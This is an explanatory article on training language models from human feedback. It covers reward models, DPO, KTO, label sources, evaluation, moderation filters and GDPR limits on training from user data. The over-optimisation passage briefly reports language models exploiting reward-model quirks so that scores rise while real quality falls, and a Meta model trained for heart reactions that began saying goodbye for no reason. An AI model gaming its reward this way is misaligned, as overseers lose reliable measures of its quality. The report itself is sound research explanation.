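# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: when collected labels should update a deployed model

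## How human labels train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its replies. A person compares two replies to the same prompt, or marks a single reply as good or bad, and training then adjusts the model to write more replies of the kind people favour. The method became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT, and developers of leading models have relied on it since.

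Once a model is in public use, people continue to judge its replies. Users rate them thumbs up or thumbs down, moderators rule on flagged replies, and contractors compare drafts. The operator has to decide whether a given set of these judgements justifies updating the model, which depends partly on how training uses them.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first fit the weights to an enormous body of text. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting problem as a mismatch of objectives, because the model has learned the statistics of text while the user wants something done. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was".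 The model gives George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

Part of the remedy is to collect good replies and train the model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. But somebody has to write those replies, and for many aims nobody can write down what makes a reply good. Chaudhari and colleagues mention humour as an example. A written test for whether a reply is funny would be hard to devise, but most people can say which of two jokes made them laugh. RLHF starts by asking people to make this kind of choice between replies.

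Lambert traces the modern form of reinforcement learning from human feedback to Christiano and colleagues in 2017. They had people choose between short clips of an agent playing Atari games, fitted a predictor to those choices, and trained the agent to score well on the predictor. Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to instruction-following language models in 2022 with InstructGPT. By Lambert's account, they used roughly 10,000 examples for the model to imitate, then 33,000 prompts with compared replies, then 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. These are small numbers for language-model training.

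### From a choice to a score

The model receives a prompt and writes two replies. They differ because the model draws each token at random from its probabilities. A person reads both and picks one. The record of that choice is called a preference label. The term also covers a judgment of a single reply.

The meaning of a worker's choice depends on the question the worker was asked. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic showed crowdworkers two possible replies at each turn of a conversation. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the better reply, while workers on the harmlessness task, who were trying to provoke the model, chose the more harmful one. A training team that lost track of the task and treated every chosen reply as the better one would have trained the model to prefer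 the more harmful replies from the harmlessness task.

Next comes the reward model, a second model that learns from the labels to predict how people would judge a reply. Developers usually build it from a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that outputs one number, the score $r$. To connect scores with choices they use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

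$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose reply A scores 1.2 and reply B scores 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Training compares this prediction with what the person did, by means of a loss, a number that is small when the prediction was good:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

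The loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The procedure then adjusts the reward model's weights slightly to lower the average loss over all the labels.

The same formula determines how hard a single label pushes on the score difference. The push equals one minus the probability the reward model gave to the person's actual choice, so it is 0.27 if the person picks A and 0.73 if the person picks B. The surprising label, B, therefore moves the reward model nearly three times as much as the expected one. Larger updates from surprising labels let the reward model correct its errors, but they also make a careless click on an easy pair especially damaging.

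The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to the score of every reply to a prompt leaves each prediction unchanged. A score of 1.2 therefore does not mean that a reply is good, since one bad reply can be clearly better than another. Comparing scores across prompts is also risky.

The formula also simplifies human preferences. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 88% of the time. Real groups of raters disagree and sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, concede that the formula may miss much of what people prefer but defend it as a useful approximation. Chaudhari and colleagues question the underlying assumptions that a numerical score can express what the user wants and that a trained model can approximate that score. With limited labels, they argue,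 the reward model will assign wrong values to replies unlike those it has seen. These errors matter because the next stage of training searches for new replies.

### Training the model against the score

The language model now writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. No person reads these replies. The labels act only through the reward model, which allows tens of thousands of human choices to affect how the language model replies to prompts that no labeller saw.

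Left alone, the procedure would chase the score anywhere, including into text that scores well and reads badly. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a reply, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning), and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training began. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average, over replies generated by $\pi_\theta$, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each reply is under $\pi_\theta$ than under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

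The choice of $\beta$ can greatly change the result of training. Dong and colleagues give the ideal solution to this objective, in which each reply's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the starting model wrote only the two replies above, A with a score of 1.2 and B with a score of 0.2, and wrote each half the time. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model writes A 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ it writes A 88% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it hardly ever writes B. The labels and the reward model are the same in all three cases, so nobody can tell how much the labels will change the model until $\beta$ and the length of the training run are fixed.

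Training can go too far even with the penalty in place. Over-optimisation means training a language model so far against a reward model that its score rises while its real quality falls. Bai and colleagues split their labels in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained a language model against one reward model and checked its progress with the other. The two agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the one held back, which suggests that the language model was exploiting peculiarities of one set of labels and improving less than its score indicated. The experiment compared only the two scores, so finding out whether people would have liked the later replies less would require asking them.

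### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning of this kind takes a lot of computation and can be unstable. According to Dong and colleagues, the standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), has to keep four large models in memory at once: the model in training, its frozen starting point, the reward model, and a model that estimates future reward. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues published a simpler alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs only the first two.

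The trick is to run the ideal solution backwards. If the best model multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then anyone who knows the two probabilities can recover the score: it equals $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two replies to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that applies directly to the language model:

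$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}\right)$$

Before training, both ratios are one and the loss is 0.69, the value for a 50/50 guess. If training makes the chosen reply 20 times as probable as it was and the rejected reply one-seventh as probable, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the quantity in brackets is about 0.5 and the loss is 0.47.

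Dong and colleagues note that, in the ideal case, DPO produces the same model as the longer method that trains a reward model first. In practice, DPO is easier to tune and needs less computing. But plain DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset, and it doesn't produce a separate reward model that can score new replies.

It also needs pairs of replies to the same prompt, shown to the same person, but most people who judge a deployed model see only one reply.

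### Who does the labelling

Pairs usually come from paid annotators, who follow instructions and see what the developer chooses to show them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were, answered set questions (such as whether a reply was a needless refusal or a stock phrase) and rewrote poor replies. Some judged recorded conversations from the product, while others chatted with a character and judged it turn by turn.

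Moderators produce labels as a by-product of other work. When an automatic check or a complaint flags a reply, a moderator decides whether it breaks the content rules, which set out in writing what replies are acceptable, and marks it "acceptable" or "not acceptable". An "acceptable" label doesn't mean the reply was good, so treating it as a thumbs-up changes its meaning.

Users are the largest group of labellers and get the least instruction. They leave user signals such as a thumbs-up, an emoji reaction, a kept edit or a request to try again. Nie and colleagues trained small models to predict several of these signals, including whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They found the signals noisy even after heavy filtering and kept the annotators' preferences as the main source of reward. They used only two of the signals they tried, continued conversation and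 thumbs-up, to help pick training examples, and they call the use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open question. The users who give ratings are also an unusual minority with their own biases.

In a hypothetical example, an assistant drafts 100,000 replies a week. A moderation filter automatically checks the drafts and withholds some before users see them.

| One week of the invented assistant | Replies |
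|---|---|
| Drafted | 100,000 |
| Withheld by the filter | 5,000 |
| Shown to users | 95,000 |
| Rated by users (1% of those shown) | 950 |
| Thumbs up | 665 |
| Thumbs down | 285 |

Seventy per cent of the ratings are favourable. The ratings cover fewer than one draft in a hundred and none of the 5,000 withheld drafts, which users never saw. This assistant would need about 35 weeks to collect as many ratings as InstructGPT had prompts for its reward model. Each rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply, but the Bradley-Terry loss and DPO both need comparisons between replies, so neither can use the ratings as they stand.

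### Learning from single ratings

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, devised a loss for exactly this kind of label. The initials stand for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the two psychologists whose account of how people weigh gains and losses lies behind the formula. For each rated reply the procedure computes $r = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which measures how much more probable the reply has become since training began. It compares $r$ with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of how far the model as a whole has drifted:

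$$\text{loss}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{for a reply rated good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big)\big] & \text{for a reply rated bad}\end{cases}$$

A good reply lowers the loss when its probability rises by more than the general drift, $z_0$, and a bad reply lowers it when its probability rises by less or falls. Crude changes that make all sorts of text more probable also raise $z_0$, so they don't lower the loss. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, this forces the model to learn what is particular to the replies that people liked.

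The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" recommends, based on experiments, that the weighted count of good examples be between 1 and 1.5 times the weighted count of bad ones. With both weights at their default of 1, the invented assistant's 665 thumbs-up and 285 thumbs-down give a ratio of 2.33, well above that range. Its operator could leave $\lambda_D$ at 1 and set $\lambda_U$ between 1.56 and 2.33, so that each thumbs-down counts about twice as much as a thumbs-up. Where avoiding bad replies matters more than producing good ones, as with toxic language, the paper suggests giving bad examples more total weight than good ones, which here requires a $\lambda_U$ above 2.33. Someone has to choose the value of $\lambda_U$, because the labels do not determine it.

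Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with KTO after discarding up to 90% of the good examples, and it still outperformed a model trained with DPO on the full set of pairs. In another experiment they kept only one reply per prompt, which removed every pair and cut the data by 72%. The KTO model's replies then won 63% of comparisons with a reference reply, against 60% for DPO, but the margin of error was nearly four points either way, so it is safer to conclude only that KTO did no worse than DPO. GPT-4 judged these comparisons. The training data came from public research sets rather than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a product's users, and the researchers call for tests on deployed models.

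The advice on choosing between KTO and DPO is sensible. It recommends KTO for single ratings, especially when good and bad ratings are unbalanced. For pairs, the choice depends on label quality, and DPO does better when labels are consistent. With KTO, examples far out of line with the current model have little effect on training, which limits the harm from mislabelled data but also makes the model slow to learn things that are hard but true.

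When labels conflict, a model trained with DPO can still favor the reply that fewer people prefer. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A and 40% prefer B. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal DPO model still writes B more often than A if the starting model was more than about 58 times as likely to write B. Gaps of that size are common between whole replies, because a reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its many tokens. The penalty for moving away from the starting model causes this effect. Training through a reward model has the same ideal solution, so it can produce the same result.

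### Nothing changes until someone runs training

When a user gives a response a thumbs-down, the system stores the rating in a database. Storing ratings, however many, does not change the model's weights, so the next user who asks the same question gets a response drawn from the same probabilities. People often mistakenly believe that a chat assistant learns from a rating as soon as someone gives it.

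Labels affect users only after several steps. Developers select labels for a dataset and fit a reward model to them, which leaves the assistant unchanged. They then use reinforcement learning, DPO or KTO to train a candidate, a new version of the assistant that has not yet been deployed. An update, meaning a change to the deployed model's weights, happens only when the operator replaces the deployed model with the candidate. The operator can stop after any of these steps and still have the labels. The Meta team repeated the whole sequence for each generation of its model and compared several candidates before choosing one to deploy.

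Developers can train a model on human labels once, in rounds or continuously. Training once means collecting a fixed set of labels, fitting the model to them and stopping. The labels describe replies from an older model, however, and the new one may soon write quite differently. Dong and colleagues point out that in Anthropic's 2022 runs the trained model gave its replies, on average, more than $e^{25}$ times the probability that the starting model did. Training in rounds addresses this by deploying the new model, collecting labels on its replies and training again. Each round therefore has on-policy data, meaning replies and labels from the same version of the model that is being trained. Bai and colleagues did this about once a week with crowdworkers. In continuous training, new labels change the weights almost as soon as they arrive, which leaves little time for anyone to check the labels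 or the updated model.

### What current practice has added

The 2022 InstructGPT recipe is still a recognisable part of today's training, but developers now use other methods and many more stages. Lambert divides present-day post-training (everything after the initial fitting to text) into imitation, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers to mathematics or coding problems, so no human label is needed. For several recent models, developers first trained separate specialist models, nine or more according to some reports, and then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists can do.

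For replies that no program can check, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria for a particular prompt. Another language model applies the criteria one by one, and a formula combines the results into a score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as a third kind of reward in post-training, alongside human feedback and verifiable rewards, and warns that they make the outcome depend heavily on the judging model.

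Human choices can also be used earlier, to train the models that write and apply a rubric. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses ordinary preference pairs, each made up of two replies and a record of which one was preferred. One model learns to write the rubric and another learns to judge replies by it. Both are rewarded when the verdict matches the recorded preference.

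## What labels can do without retraining

An operator can use collected labels without ever retraining the model. A moderator's ruling or a user's thumbs-down is evidence of how the current model behaves, and the operator can act on it by changing the prompt, the moderation filter or the content rules. These changes usually take far less time than a training run and are much easier to undo.

### Measuring quality over time

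The simplest use of labels is to count them. A hypothetical assistant received 665 thumbs-up from 950 ratings in one week, or 70%. If the share falls to 67% the next week, the operator can't tell whether the assistant got worse, because with 950 ratings a week, chance alone can move the share up or down by about four points from one week to the next.

The users may also have changed. Students preparing for exams might rate more harshly than the usual users, which would lower the share of positive ratings even if the model stayed the same. The operator can avoid this problem by giving every version of the model the same prompts. But users don't see these replies, so the operator needs a way to predict how users would have rated them.

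Meta built such a predictor from heart emojis. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can leave a heart on a reply, and do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to estimate, from the conversation so far and the reply, the probability that the reply would get a heart. The training set had a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts. When tested on later conversations it had not seen, the model ranked replies with hearts above replies without them about 85% of the time.

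To measure a new version of the chatbot, the team had it answer a fixed set of 10,000 real user prompts, scored each reply with the heart model and averaged the scores. They compared these averages with the results of past A/B tests, in which Meta randomly assigned users to different versions and counted the hearts. Across ten versions, the average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often live users gave hearts.

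This result is useful because live users rarely leave hearts. If two groups of users each received a million messages, each group would leave only about 1,000 hearts, and a difference of less than about 9% in the heart rate would be hard to tell from chance. The heart model gives an estimate before any user sees the new version. Han and colleagues propose using it to check each version before release, so a team can hold back one whose score has dropped.

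However, with only ten versions, a correlation of 0.95 is compatible, by the usual formula, with a true value anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99. Meta also redacted the numbers on the published plot, so outsiders can't see how far off the worst prediction was. None of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts. When Meta did train for hearts, the most heavily trained version started saying goodbye for no reason.

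Han and colleagues warn against using the score alone. They want separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety, because the heart model mostly detects a positive tone. It was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so a team that relied on hearts alone could release a model that sounds positive but gives wrong drug doses. It also gave low scores to some correct refusals, since people seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request.

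### Comparing candidates

People can also compare two versions directly. Before Meta released a new model for its AI characters, Nie and colleagues had annotators chat with the old and new versions at once and pick the better reply at each turn. The conversation then continued from one of the two replies, chosen at random regardless of which one the annotator preferred, so that the history didn't gradually come to suit one model.

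Before the public launch, each new version beat its predecessor in between 50.2% and 52.5% of these comparisons. Detecting differences this small takes many labels. With 1,500 comparisons, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so even a 52.5% win rate would be barely distinguishable from 50%.

Public "arenas" do the same with many models at once. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes. The operator then uses the Bradley-Terry formula to give each model one score, instead of scoring single replies. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena run by the French government. By February 2026 the arena had collected more than 250,000 votes and offered 104 models, which it reaches through outside providers. It publishes a new ranking every week. Under the licence, other developers may train on some of the published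 data, but they may use replies from proprietary models and some open ones only for analysis and evaluation.

Termignon and colleagues call their ranking indicative because its voters are self-selected and choose the prompts. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) adds that the data from Arena, the best-known of these sites, do not identify the voters, and one person may have voted many times. A thousand votes from fifty people are weaker evidence than a thousand votes from a thousand people, but a margin of error that treats every vote as independent does not account for this.

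Noise matters most when a team has many candidates to choose from. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers submitted two identical copies of a model to Arena without telling its operators. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. That 17-point gap is as large as most of the gains between Meta's successive versions, and on the usual scale it means the higher-scoring model should win about 52% of the time. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is unsurprising. But a team that tests twenty candidates and keeps the top scorer will tend to pick one that was lucky as well as good, and its score will overstate its quality. The team can correct for this by collecting fresh labels on the winner and reporting only the score from those labels.

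### Setting the filter's threshold

Many moderation filters give each draft a score, such as an estimated probability that it breaks the content rules, and withhold the draft if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose the invented assistant's filter has a threshold of 0.5, and the operator is considering raising it to 0.7. Of the 5,000 drafts that the filter withholds each week, 1,200 score between the two values. The change would release only these drafts, so they are the ones to label.

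The operator draws 300 of the 1,200 at random and asks moderators to judge each one against the content rules. Fifteen of the 300, or 5%, break the rules.

| If the operator loosens the threshold | Best estimate per week | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld replies released | 1,200 | |
| Replies that break the rules | 60 | 37 to 97 |
| Acceptable replies restored | 1,140 | 1,103 to 1,163 |

The range accounts only for sampling error. It holds only if later weeks resemble this one and the moderators judged correctly. If they wrongly mark 2% of acceptable replies as violations, about six of the fifteen violations are mistakes and the true figure is about 37 a week rather than 60.

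On the best estimate, the looser threshold restores 19 acceptable replies for every violation it lets through. That could be a good trade if the violations are mild swearing but a terrible one if they are instructions for self-harm, so the moderators should record the type of each violation. Even if a sample of 300 labeled replies contains no violations of the worst kind, their true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 12 replies a week.

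To go ahead, the operator changes one number in the filter's settings. Moderators can sample the newly released replies the following week, and the operator can restore the old threshold if the violations are worse than expected.

### Changing a filter by relabelling its precedents

Changing a filter's threshold makes it stricter or looser overall, but can't implement a new rule that, for example, permits a complaint about one former partner but still forbids the same complaint about all men. Usually, people label many examples under the new rule and retrain the filter. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network known abroad as RedNote, in which moderators change the labels on stored examples and the filter looks them up.

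A model called NoteCap first turns a post into a structured summary containing the six to eight most suspicious passages, quoted word for word, and the post's main claim, topic and style of expression. A second model converts the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system then retrieves the 16 most similar posts from a library of precedents that moderators have labelled.

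Each precedent has its own similarity threshold and counts as a vote for its label only if the new post is at least that similar to it. The team set these thresholds with separate labelled posts, balancing the violations each precedent would catch against the safe posts it would wrongly flag. A precedent whose violation is implied or ironic gets a higher threshold, so it counts only for close matches. If nine of the 16 precedents qualify, five labelled "high risk", three "medium risk" and one "safe", the post is labelled high risk. A tie goes to the label whose precedents are more similar on average, and a post with no qualifying precedent goes to a human moderator.

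When the content rules change, moderators search the library for affected precedents by similarity and keyword, then revise their labels. Similar posts get the new verdict from then on, and neither model changes.

Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about relations between men and women, which 20 moderators had sorted into four risk levels. The team then introduced four exemptions, such as those for factual statements about one individual and for purely educational legal advice. These changed the correct label of 10,000 posts, though the text of the posts stayed the same. For comparison, the team fine-tuned a large language model to classify the posts. In the results below, precision is the share of posts assigned to a risk level that belonged there, and recall is the share of posts belonging to a level that were assigned to it. Both are averaged over the four levels.

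| | Original rules: precision / recall | Revised rules: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |

The large gap under the revised rules is hard to interpret because Lu and colleagues do not state whether they retrained the fine-tuned model on the revised labels. If they didn't, a fall of roughly this size would be expected, since a fifth of the answers the model had learned were now wrong, and retraining might have recovered much of the loss. The results under the original rules are a fairer comparison. CaseLaw led by about seven points there, which is still a good result for a method that uses labels by looking them up.

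The paper calls the method "training-free", but only the rule changes need no training. The team had already trained NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts, and the embedding model was also pretrained. The library also needs many labels. On F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, the system scored 64.0% with 1,000 precedents and 83.8% with 40,000. The score fell to 69.3% when the 40,000 precedents included eight times as many examples of the most common label as of the rarest. A small project couldn't reproduce this cheaply. The tests used people's posts and comments, so how well the method would screen an assistant's replies is unknown, although I see nothing in it that depends on who wrote the text.

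### Finding faults in prompts and content rules

Some faults come from the instructions given to the model, and the operator can use labels to find which instruction to fix. The hypothetical assistant gets 285 thumbs-down a week, few enough for one person to read in a day or two. If 40 of them concern replies that restate the question at length before answering, adding a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation) may be enough to fix the problem. The operator can test the new line by rerunning the same prompts and asking people to compare the old and new replies.

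Faults in content rules show up as disagreement between moderators. If two moderators disagree about how a rule applies to a reply, one of them may have made a mistake, but if they keep disagreeing about the same clause, the clause is probably unclear. Someone then has to rewrite it, because training a model on those labels would reproduce the confusion, and training the moderators better wouldn't help much.

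*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a procedure. The team wrote a content rule and had a language model reword it without changing its meaning. An automatic labelling tool then judged the same texts under both wordings. When the verdicts differed, people read the text, decided which verdict was more faithful to the rule and revised the wording that had caused the problem. They repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed closely, with an F1 above 0.9. People had to read only the mismatches, which saved a great deal of labelling, but the method misses errors when both wordings lead the tool to the same wrong verdict.

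The team used the finished rules to train CoPE, a classifier that takes a written rule and a text as input. An operator can change its verdicts by editing the rule. To make it follow the wording instead of general notions of what is offensive, Chakrabarti and colleagues trained it on contradictory rules, so that the same text violated one rule but was acceptable under another. CoPE reached an F1 of 91% on hate speech, against 87% for GPT-4o, but only 73% on harassment. The developers were testing their own product, and only in English. As with CaseLaw, being able to change rules without retraining depends on earlier training.

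### Handling appeals

If the assistant tells users when it has withheld a reply, they can ask for a human moderator to review the decision. The moderator's ruling is a label whose main use is immediate, because the user should get the reply or an explanation without waiting for the next training run. The ruling can also become a precedent in a library such as CaseLaw's, which stores the reasons for each label so that people can audit them later.

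Appeals are a poor measure of the filter's overall accuracy, however. If 200 users appeal in a week and moderators side with 80 of them, 40% of appeals succeed, but most people who appeal feel wronged, and someone seeking forbidden material has little reason to ask for a review. To estimate how often the filter errs, the operator needs a random sample of everything it withheld. Appeals are better for finding the kinds of mistake that a small random sample would miss.

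### Labels that training would spoil

Every measurement described so far needs labels that the model hasn't learned from, so the operator keeps some labelled examples, called a held-out set, out of training. Once a model trains on them, a good score may only show that it has learned those examples.

Training on similar material can have much the same effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data, then tested them on ArenaHard, a benchmark whose results closely follow Arena's. Adding Arena data raised performance on ArenaHard by an estimated 112% in relative terms, with limited gains on other tasks. Some of the rise may be real improvement on the kind of prompts Arena's visitors write, but a team that looked only at ArenaHard would have greatly overestimated its model's overall improvement.

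The operator should therefore set aside whole conversations for evaluation, and preferably whole users, since one person tends to ask similar things many times. Nie and colleagues kept their evaluation conversations separate from their training conversations. Han and colleagues tested their heart model on conversations that took place after the last training example, which also shows whether its predictions hold up over time.

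A held-out set can become less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody trains on it. If a team checks fifty candidates against the same 500 labels and keeps the best, it has begun to fit its choice to those labels. The team therefore needs new labels from time to time, and some that nobody consults until the final decision.

The operator can move a held-out label into training later, but a label used in training can't be held out again for that model or any model built from it. When in doubt, it makes sense to hold labels out first.

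### When the weights have to stay as they are

Many operators can't retrain the model they use. A company that rents a model from a vendor can usually send it prompts and filter its replies, but it can't change the weights unless the vendor offers fine-tuning. It can still use labels to improve the prompt and filter, compare vendors, and detect changes the vendor makes to the model. If the share of acceptable replies to a fixed set of prompts drops sharply overnight and the operator changed nothing, a change by the vendor is the first explanation to check.

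An experiment may also need a fixed model. An operator testing a new system prompt on half of its users shouldn't update the model during the test, because the result would mix the prompt's effects on two different models. The same applies to a six-month study of how people's trust in an assistant develops.

Projects often have too few labels to retrain a model. Han and colleagues trained their predictor on 100,000 hearts, which at one heart per thousand messages corresponds to about 100 million messages. The invented assistant shows 95,000 replies a week and would take about 20 years to show that many. Smaller training sets can work, but a project of this size will get more from using 300 well-chosen labels to set a filter threshold than from trying to copy Meta.

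Leaving the weights alone also lets the operator train later, provided it stores enough context with each label. A thumbs-up stored by itself is nearly useless after a year. The record should include the full conversation, the model version, the system prompt, the filter's score, the question the labeller answered, and the content rules in force at the time. Even then, labels lose value as the model and its users change, and the operator needs permission to train on them.

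### The case against waiting

While the operator waits, a known fault keeps harming people. If labels show that 0.5% of the replies users see contain a dangerous error, the invented assistant produces about 475 such replies a week. Waiting three months for a larger dataset would mean about 6,000 more. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody in particular seems responsible for leaving the model unchanged, whereas it is obvious who made a bad update.

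Waiting to retrain is easier to defend if a prompt change or a stricter filter has already stopped most of the harm. These stopgaps have drawbacks, since users get no answer when the filter withholds a reply, and a long list of special instructions can make the model worse at other things. They also can't fix some faults. Wrong advice about a drug dose can read exactly like right advice, and a filter that can't tell them apart will either pass both or block both.

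An update can also be small. Nie and colleagues used direct preference optimisation on a small set of preference pairs to patch urgent safety and style problems, and found that it remained effective in production. When labels clearly identify a serious fault that neither the prompt nor the filter can contain, a small patch like this is probably better than collecting labels for another three months.

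## Legal and contractual limits on training from user traffic

Having a label does not give an operator the right to train on it. A user who reports a bad reply expects someone to look into it, and the operator may be allowed to store the report and fix the fault but not to add the conversation to a training set. The limits come mostly from data-protection law and contracts with users and vendors. A few products, such as medical software, are also subject to rules about changing a system after approval.

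### Purpose and legal basis

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. Chat logs contain a lot of this information, because they are linked to user accounts and people mention names, illnesses and disputes with their employers. The regulation also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there.

The purpose limitation rule in Article 5 requires a company to specify why it collects personal data and bars it from later using the data for an incompatible purpose. Suppose the invented assistant's feedback button reads "Help us investigate this reply". Investigating covers reading the conversation and probably correcting the system prompt. Changing the weights that produce everyone's replies is a further purpose, and the operator would have to show that it is compatible with the first. That assessment would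 consider how closely the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the data are and how the change could affect the user. If the operator had relied on the user's consent for the investigation, it would generally need new consent for training.

Training also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. The realistic choices are consent and legitimate interest. Legitimate interest lets a company proceed without consent if users' interests and rights do not override its own. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how those authorities should test a claim of legitimate interest in AI.

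The interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real. Developing a chat assistant can qualify. The training must also be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the purpose just as well. An operator will find this condition hard to meet if it could fix the fault with one line in the system prompt or with annotators' labels on invented prompts.

Then the authority weighs the company's interest against the users', and much depends on what users could reasonably expect. According to the EDPB, a paragraph in the privacy policy does not settle what they could expect. It also matters whether the data would change the service only for the person who supplied them or for all customers, and training on ratings changes it for everyone. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh the rights of users who had no reason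 to expect such use, particularly children.

When a company processes users' data on the basis of legitimate interest, users can object for reasons specific to their situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. As extra safeguards, the EDPB suggests a waiting period between collecting data and training on it, and an opt-out that requires no reason.

Data about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation have stronger protection, and legitimate interest alone is not enough to justify processing them. The EDPB cites a court ruling that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at that point, the prohibition on processing sensitive data covers the whole set unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but people can give it only for themselves, so a user who mentions her sister's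 diabetes can't consent for her sister.

### Deleting a label after training

Before training, an operator can delete a label from the database in seconds. Training on the label slightly changes many weights, and later examples change the same weights again, so no group of weights holds that label alone and the operator can't remove it directly. The sure way to undo its effect is to return to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the label and repeat the training without it. If the label was used to train a reward model, the operator also has to retrain the reward model, and then every candidate model trained on its scores.

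Whether the law requires this depends partly on whether the person's data remain in the model. The EDPB says trained models are not always anonymous, because personal data can stay "absorbed" in the weights and sometimes be extracted. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant, and the company needs evidence of that. A single thumbs-down probably leaves little trace of the person who gave it, but the attached conversation could leave more, especially if the operator trains the model to reproduce a reply that contains a name.

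If a company trained a model unlawfully, an authority can fine it or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, if this is proportionate. The EDPB also expects a company that deploys another developer's model to check whether the developer broke the law in making it, for example by looking for findings by a court or an authority.

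A waiting period before training benefits the operator as well as users. If the operator holds ratings for 30 days and a user changes her mind in that time, it only has to delete her ratings. If she asks for deletion after training, the operator may also have to consider whether to rebuild the model.

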